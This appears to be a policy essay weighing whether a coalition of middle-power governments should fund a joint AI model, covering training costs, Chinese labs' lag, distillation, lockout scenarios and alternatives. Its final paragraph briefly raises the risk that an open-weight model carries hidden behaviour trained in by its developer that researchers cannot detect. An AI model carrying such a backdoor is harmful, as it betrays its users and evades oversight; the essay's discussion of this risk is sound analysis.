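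But these sums cover only the final run, as DeepSeek pointed out. If the final run took the same share of research computing at Moonshot as at Z.ai (12 percent) or MiniMax (23 percent), all the research computing behind Kimi K2.5 cost between $35 million and $100 million. That excludes salaries, data and the cost of owning a cluster. Leicht says training at scale has become much more expensive since 2025.

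Even $100 million is very little by American standards. The Chinese companies show that a capable team can build a good model for far less than Leicht's $500 billion if it accepts a lag and somebody else goes first.

### How much distillation explains

American officials and companies attribute Chinese developers' progress to distillation, which here means training on the answers of American models. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several, and Chinese officials reportedly defended it as a standard technique.

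Distillation works, and it doesn't take much data. According to Epoch AI, developers have distilled DeepSeek-R1 into smaller models with about 4 billion tokens. MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. Epoch AI roughly estimates, from patchy evidence, that distillation can make training several times more efficient across a broad range of tasks. For example, the open model Olmo 3, whose training included distillation, beat others of its size with a sixth as many training tokens.

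A several-fold gain from distillation would explain much of the Chinese record. For a follower with a tenth of the leader's computing and a half-year delay in learning new methods, the lag formula gives 12 months. If distillation makes the follower's computing four times as effective, the formula gives about 7 months, close to what the stricter tests show. A gain of that size would also account for most of the unexplained difference between Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5. But better methods of Moonshot's own could have had the same effect, and the numbers don't distinguish the two explanations.

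There are good reasons to doubt that distillation alone explains Moonshot's results. Small models distilled from a larger one lose much of the larger model's ability. On difficult science questions, DeepSeek-R1 scored 71.5 percent, while distilled models with 32 billion and 1.5 billion weights scored 62.1 and 33.8 percent. Copying answers is also a poor substitute for reinforcement learning on a model's own attempts, so a follower still has to build training environments. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro outscored every closed model that had been public before September, and the company had less than two months to learn from Fable 5.1 before Artificial Analysis tested Kimi, so it must have done much of the work itself.

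Distilling American models would be harder for a coalition. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict the use of distillation to build competitors, and governments that need Nvidia's chips can hardly break those terms on a large scale. American laboratories could also limit their best models to selected customers. The coalition could legally learn from open-weight models or continue training one, but it would then start as far behind as the Chinese models and add its own delay.

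### The middle powers' own developers

Mistral is the strongest of the middle powers' developers. It raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, mostly from the Dutch company ASML, and later borrowed for its data center near Paris. Outside estimates are that it used around 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train Mistral Large 2, released in July 2024. Five months later, DeepSeek trained V3, a stronger model, with a sixth of that compute. So, at least until then, Mistral's final training runs were large enough to produce a model as strong as V3, and its methods or data must have been worse than DeepSeek's.

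Computing power for a single training run is even less of an obstacle now. Mistral could repeat Kimi K2.5's training run in five days at its new site, with about 35,000 H100 equivalents. But Mistral also uses its computing power to earn money, and Brookings describes its expansion into hosting other companies' models and selling computing capacity. Brookings sees Mistral's growing dependence on Nvidia's hardware and on Microsoft's money and customers as a sign of the pressure on a lone European champion.

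Cohere has aimed lower, selling models that businesses and governments can run on their own machines. It raised about $600 million from investors in 2025, before the Canadian government's promise of up to C$1.6 billion. Its Command A model, from 2025, has 111 billion weights and runs on two chips. Cohere does not publish how much computing it uses for training. In 2024 its German partner, Aleph Alpha, largely gave up competing on general-purpose models and turned to helping companies use AI. Leicht thinks the best researchers regard companies like Mistral and Cohere as failed players and would not join a project built around them.

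In 2025 South Korea's government pledged about ₩530 billion ($390 million) to five teams competing to build national models, and it drops the weakest at regular reviews. The 26,000 H100 equivalents that the government bought that year could perform about 8 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. An equal split would give each of the five teams 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, almost three times the amount used to train Kimi K2.5. The contest gives South Korea several chances of success, but no team gets enough computing power for a frontier run.

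The South Korean government points out that Epoch AI added four Korean models from the first half of 2026 to its list of notable models. In 2025 the list gained 59 American models, 35 Chinese and 8 Korean. Brookings calls this striking for a country with such limited resources, but accepts that the Korean models are not on par with the best. A place on the list is also weak evidence of how close a model is to the frontier.

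All of these developers publish weights for at least some of their models. On the October index, the leading model scored 58, and no model with published weights scored above 32. Any open model from Mistral, Cohere or South Korea that Artificial Analysis tested was therefore at least 26 points behind, and probably more.

The closest example of a publicly funded project is Apertus, a national model that a consortium of Swiss universities trained on public supercomputers. As Mozilla notes, the consortium released the weights, data and training code. The larger version came out in September 2025, with 70 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens. That works out at 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly more than Kimi K2.5, yet Apertus was at best about as good as Llama 3.1 70B, released the year before. The Swiss team used only data that it considered legally safe, covered more than a thousand languages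 and did little reinforcement learning. It was not trying to reach the frontier, but a coalition of governments would be tempted to make the same choices.

### What computing can and can't do

Nobody has come close to the frontier without a lot of computing power, and no Chinese lab has overtaken the leaders overall. Epoch AI doubts that clever methods can fully make up for having a tenth of the leaders' computing power, since the leaders can also copy published ideas and have more chips to test their own. Google and OpenAI, both of which had plenty of computing power, developed most of the important recent innovations, including reasoning models.

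Beyond a certain point, more chips have not reliably produced better models. Anthropic is ahead of Google with about a quarter as much computing power, and Moonshot's best model is ahead of Amazon's. Apertus and Kimi K2.5 took about the same amount of computing power to train, and the difference in their performance comes from data, post-training and experience. A coalition that spent its whole budget on data centers could easily end up like Meta in 2025, with ample computing power but no leading model.

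Skilled people matter a great deal, but not all of them need to be paid millions. Junior researchers at DeepSeek earn roughly $100,000 to $200,000 a year, according to Epoch AI, compared with about $350,000 at OpenAI and Anthropic. Even after adjusting for the cost of living, researchers at the American companies earn about twice as much. DeepSeek can hire from the many good engineers who want to stay in China. Europe and Canada have fewer people with experience of large training runs and lose many to American companies. Canada attracted $4.3 billion of private AI investment in 2025, a third of China's total, but did not produce a model close to Kimi.

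The Chinese record is mildly encouraging for a coalition with a middling budget. MiniMax and Z.ai together had less than a tenth of Anthropic's computing budget in 2025, an average of less than 5 percent each. A $100 billion project would have about 4 percent of a leader's research computing in 2029 and would be 1.4 years behind by the formula. Z.ai lagged by only 6 to 7 months in cybersecurity, which suggests that the formula may be too pessimistic for a follower with an experienced team and the freedom to distill.

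These companies are a small and unrepresentative sample. The Chinese laboratories that people compare with OpenAI are the survivors of a crowded market in which many others fell behind. If a coalition funds a single laboratory, it is more likely to get an average one than another Moonshot. South Korea's contest reduces that risk but splits the computing among the contestants.

A government project would also work differently from these companies. Zuckerberg could sideline an organisation within months and spend billions on its replacement. A laboratory that answers to 29 governments would struggle to dismiss its leaders after a bad model, especially if each country had its own site and staff to protect. But unlike Mistral, it would not have to sell computing capacity to survive. xAI took two years to reach the frontier with a single owner and no need for political approval, so two years is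 a reasonable lower limit for a coalition starting from nothing.

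## What a model behind the frontier is worth

A coalition with $100 billion would probably have a model about a year behind the leaders. Leicht thinks such a model would not make up for a cut-off like the one in June. He argues that if Washington keeps the best models from foreigners, a weaker model cannot protect the coalition from countries that have better ones. If Washington does let foreigners use the best models, the coalition could buy access and spend its money on using AI well.

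Leicht concedes that a model behind the frontier has some uses. Its owners could run it privately, train it further on data they don't want to share, and depend a little less on American companies. He thinks these uses justify ordinary support for firms such as Mistral but not a large joint project.

### If Washington restricts the best models

The June order lasted less than three weeks, and Anthropic's older models kept running. A coalition model a year behind the frontier would probably have been no better than those older models, so it would have made little difference.

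Earlier access did not help either. Winter-Levy and two Carnegie colleagues point out that Anthropic had given governments and institutions in 15 partner countries access to Mythos less than two weeks before the order.

Future restrictions may be more finely graded. *Against Comparative Advantage*, an essay by a former member of the British government's Foundation Model Taskforce, describes access as a spectrum. OpenAI already limits its life sciences model to approved users. On a trip to Japan, the US Treasury secretary reportedly told the government that selected Japanese banks would get Mythos. The US government or the companies could also give some countries slower responses or smaller quotas. A joint model would then mainly help organisations that missed out, and only if it was better than the older American models they could still buy.

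Leicht's argument is strongest if the lockout is long and complete. Followers learn a lot by using and distilling the leaders' models, which they could not do without access to them. The leaders would also have better coding agents, so the gap would grow.

How much it matters to be behind the frontier depends on the use. In cyber defence, a small difference in capability may decide who wins. A tax office has less need of a frontier model. Garicano and Saa-Requejo, in *Three theses on AI value capture*, argue that existing models can already do much of the work of finding suspicious tax returns. The harder part for officials is legally justifying every adverse decision and defending it on appeal. During a long lockout, a country with a year-old model could therefore keep much of AI's benefit in public services but still be at a disadvantage in security.

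Dubach, in *Krugman, Fable 5, and Europe in Decline?*, compares dependence on foreign AI to living without flood insurance, which nobody prices from an average year. But a buyer still has to compare the premium with the likely loss:

yearly value = share of time locked out × (benefit of the joint model − benefit of the next-best model still available)

Suppose frontier AI adds 1 percent, or $250 billion a year, to the core coalition's economy, and that a joint model provides 70 percent of that benefit and a free open-weight model 60 percent. All three percentages are invented. The $100 billion project costs $25 billion a year. If the coalition is locked out of frontier models but can still get new open ones, the joint model is worth $25 billion a year more than the open model, so the project breaks even only if the lockout is permanent. If no other model is available, the joint model is worth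 $175 billion a year, and the project breaks even if the coalition is locked out one year in seven.

The second case overstates the joint model's advantage, because nobody can withdraw an open model that people have already downloaded. If new releases stopped, the coalition would still have the best open model released by then, so the joint model's advantage would start small and grow as the open one aged. But the coalition would have to start work before a lockout, since a new laboratory would need two to four years to produce a serious model.

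A fallback also needs chips to run on. OpenAI had roughly 840,000 H100 equivalents for serving customers at the end of 2025. The $100 billion project would have 2.3 million and could handle a similar load if it paused some of its research. The $20 billion project could handle about half as much. A coalition that left running the model to commercial cloud companies might end up relying on American ones in an emergency caused by the American government.

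### If the best models stay on sale

Buying access is much cheaper than building a model. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's customers worldwide were paying it about $68 billion a year. The $100 billion project would cost more than a third as much each year and produce a weaker model.

Importers still face risks short of a complete cut-off. Leicht, in *Import Imperatives*, written in April, distinguishes three levels:

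- **Being gouged:** the supplier raises prices or worsens its terms. Customers can protect themselves by keeping the ability to switch.
- **Being pinched:** the supplier runs short of computing, or holds some back as an oil cartel would. Nobody can stockpile AI, so importers need several suppliers and some data centers of their own.
- **Being cut off:** a country can keep secure infrastructure for its most sensitive work and have a follower somewhere among its close allies. Leicht suggests that Mistral could be a joint fallback for Europe.

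Leicht saw some insurance value in a follower two months before he published the dilemma. The two positions are compatible if the follower stays cheap. He warns that a larger one could do harm because it would fail slowly. Ministers who had put a few hundred million into a national model would be tempted to wait another year or two, and might make firms and public bodies use it in the meantime. He describes French civil servants who spend the first five minutes of a meeting trying to log in to a domestic video service, then phone each other instead.

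Garicano and Saa-Requejo propose a shared open model one or two tiers behind the frontier, partly to keep imported AI cheap. Customers can often switch models by changing a software setting, so open models limit what the leading laboratories can charge. In May 2026, a million output tokens cost $1.15 from MiniMax M2.5 and $25 from Claude Opus 4.6. The shared model would preserve this competition and give its owners an alternative if access to imported AI became restricted.

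A coalition that spent $100 billion a year on AI would need the joint model to cut its bill by a quarter to recover $25 billion a year through lower prices. Chinese models already put pressure on prices at no cost to the coalition. That pressure also seems weak. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47 percent between the second and third quarters, so many customers evidently think a better model is worth a much higher price. A reader of the essay objected that if models are becoming a commodity, Europe should support companies that use them instead of paying to join an unprofitable business.

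### The fallback argument and the by-products

*Against Comparative Advantage* accepts that American models should remain the first choice. It proposes state-backed national laboratories that would build better open models than the existing ones and keep them always available. These laboratories could later merge. Domestic companies and security agencies could adapt the models using private data. A country with a better fallback would also have a stronger position in negotiations, because it would lose less if it were cut off from American models.

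The essay proposes the fallback for areas where small differences in capability matter, but a year-old model helps least in those areas. It argues more convincingly that a defence ministry may have no good alternative, because the ministry cannot safely rely on a Chinese model and American companies have little reason to release open models that compete with their own products.

The essay's main precedent is the South Korean steelmaker POSCO. In 1969 the World Bank advised South Korea to favour machinery over steel, but by 1981 it was calling POSCO the world's most efficient steel producer. This is encouraging evidence of what a determined state can learn to do, but steel does not become obsolete within a year. POSCO could sell useful steel while it was still catching up, whereas an AI laboratory a year behind has to compete with free models.

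Abecassis and colleagues argue that the investment is "not all-or-nothing". Even a partnership that never reached the frontier could bring researchers home, collect good datasets, make AI applications cheaper to build and teach governments to use AI in public services. It might also produce commercial spin-offs, as the physics laboratory CERN has done.

A coalition could get several of these benefits, including datasets and government expertise, without training a large model. If the project closed, its most valuable remaining asset would be the data centers. In the $100 billion example, they cost $60 billion, about $19 billion of it for buildings, power and cooling. If the chips were two years old on average at closure and had lost a fifth of their value each year, they would still be worth about $24 billion. Up to about $40 billion of the investment would remain useful if demand for computing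 held up.

Abecassis and colleagues largely agree with Leicht about dependence. They write that only capabilities competitive with the frontier would make members less vulnerable. They also expect following the leaders to become more expensive over time, because the leaders collect the revenue and an economy that runs on weaker models is less efficient.

### When a joint model pays

Carnegie's two variables, the speed of progress and the gap between the best and the cheap models, produce four scenarios. Winter-Levy and colleagues define Chokepoint World as fast progress with a large gap. The table places the other three where their names suggest they belong. Its last column applies the arguments above and is not Carnegie's.

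| Scenario | Progress | Gap | Value of a joint model behind the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint World | Fast | Large | Useful in public services, weak in security, and likely to fall further behind |
| Tiered Access | Slow | Large | Highest, because good alternatives are scarce and a follower can keep up |
| Transform or Die | Fast | Small | Low, because cheap models are good and the joint one soon becomes outdated |
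| Adopt for Advantage | Slow | Small | Low, because cheap models are good enough for most uses |

A modest pool does best when progress is slow and the gap is large. When progress is slow, a coalition with a fixed number of chips falls behind less each year, and each month of lag makes less difference to capability.

In Chokepoint World, Winter-Levy and colleagues think some countries' best option may be a position in the AI supply chain that makes Washington reluctant to cut them off. They consider such positions valuable in almost every scenario.

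In late 2026 progress is fast, and the best open models are roughly three to seven months behind the frontier on most measures. These conditions are closest to the third row, where a joint model would bring little benefit. But a coalition starting in 2027 would be building for the early 2030s, and the gap could widen by then if laboratories learn to prevent distillation or governments stop the release of open models.

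A small gap doesn't guarantee a competitive market either. *Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) separates whether models are interchangeable from how much capital it takes to make them. If they are interchangeable and cheap to make, nobody needs a public one. In the future Gahntz calls "Brent Crude AI", they are interchangeable but so expensive to make that only giant companies can supply them. A publicly funded producer might then be worth having even if its model was unremarkable, because it could stop the others from raising prices.

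### Other uses of the money

Leicht and Ball (2026), in *The Race Worth Winning*, argue that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. Spending on adoption can also go wrong. Garicano and Saa-Requejo note that the United States spent $27 billion on digitising hospital records from 2009, about one year's cost of the $100 billion project. More than a decade later, doctors were spending roughly half their day completing those records.

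#### Industrial AI

Brookings proposes that middle powers concentrate on AI for power grids, water systems, railways, ports and hospitals. Buyers in these sectors care who operates a system and which country's law applies, so suppliers from middle powers would not have to compete on price alone. They would struggle to do that against China, which accounted for 54 percent of the world's industrial robot installations in 2024. Public authorities in Europe, Japan and South Korea would open their tenders to one another's companies to give these suppliers a bigger market. Competing manufacturers could train a shared model without raw data leaving their factories.

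This would be expensive and slow. Noetra, for example, plans its robotics model for around fiscal year 2030. But such a system can be worth buying even if the general model it is built on is not the best. Brookings still proposes that the coalition pool money for some large training runs, and use American or Chinese open models wherever it could adapt them cheaply and securely.

American laboratories could supply the models instead. In *Forging a Pax Silica*, Leicht thinks it would be easier to persuade Germany to make industrial components powered by American AI, in exchange for access to that AI, than to build its own models.

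Caffarra (2026), a competition economist, calls this bargain "a narrative of vassalage" in *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI*. A model embedded in a manufacturer would take in its trade secrets, prices and correspondence, and process them on an American cloud company's machines. Caffarra argues that profits go to whoever has more bargaining power, which depends on having an alternative. A factory deeply integrated with one model has lost its alternative, and no contract holds for long as circumstances change. European businesses had already built on American search engines and app stores because they believed the platforms needed them and would share the profits fairly. Caffarra wants Europe to build its own computing and software in an earlier version of the argument, *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding* (2026).

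Garicano and Saa-Requejo's claim that customers can easily switch is compatible with Caffarra's objection because the two apply to different cases. A company that sends questions to a model can change supplier in an afternoon, but one whose production has been run by a supplier's agents for years cannot, unless it owns the software that connects the model to its machines and keeps the data used to adapt the model. Caffarra's objection is therefore a strong reason to pay for portable software and European data centers, but a weaker reason to pay for a new general model, since Caffarra also counts open-weight models among Europe's alternatives.

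#### Negotiated access

Governments could negotiate access for their whole economies instead of leaving each firm to accept a supplier's standard terms. Forethought, a research group, wants middle powers to insist on the same commercial terms that American companies get. Chatham House notes that siding with a superpower saves money and time but leaves a country exposed if the superpower's priorities change.

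A coalition would have more to bargain with than any one member. guywj, in *The Future's Not Set*, describes Judith Dada's proposal to combine Dutch lithography machines, South Korean memory, Japanese chipmaking equipment, Canadian and Norwegian energy, and German industrial data. *Against Comparative Advantage* questions whether this would work, because a country has leverage only if it can endure Washington's retaliation.

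Negotiating access to American models costs little money, but it uses the same leverage that a joint laboratory would need. If the coalition had already threatened to withhold lithography machines to protect its chip supply, as Leicht suggests, it could not easily repeat the threat to get access to the models.

#### Free Chinese models

Chinese open-weight models are the cheapest alternative, and Brookings thinks they weaken the commercial case for developing another general model. But Chinese developers could stop releasing them. Abecassis and colleagues expect security agencies to oppose the release of open models once they become dangerous enough. Companies also have commercial reasons to stop, and *Against Comparative Advantage* notes that Alibaba had kept its two latest Qwen models closed. Moonshot was still publishing the weights of its best models in November 2026.

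A small joint team could turn these models into a fallback by testing each new release, adapting it and keeping it running on public machines. Even at Leicht's salary figures, 300 people would cost about $1 billion a year. If releases stopped, the team would still have the best free model available at that point and some experience in improving it.

A team building on another developer's free model could not rule out hidden behaviour that the developer had trained into it, because researchers have no reliable way to find such behaviour. For defence and other sensitive work, a coalition would therefore have to train its own model from scratch. The final run would cost a few hundred million dollars at 10^26 FLOP, and the model would probably be weaker than the free ones.
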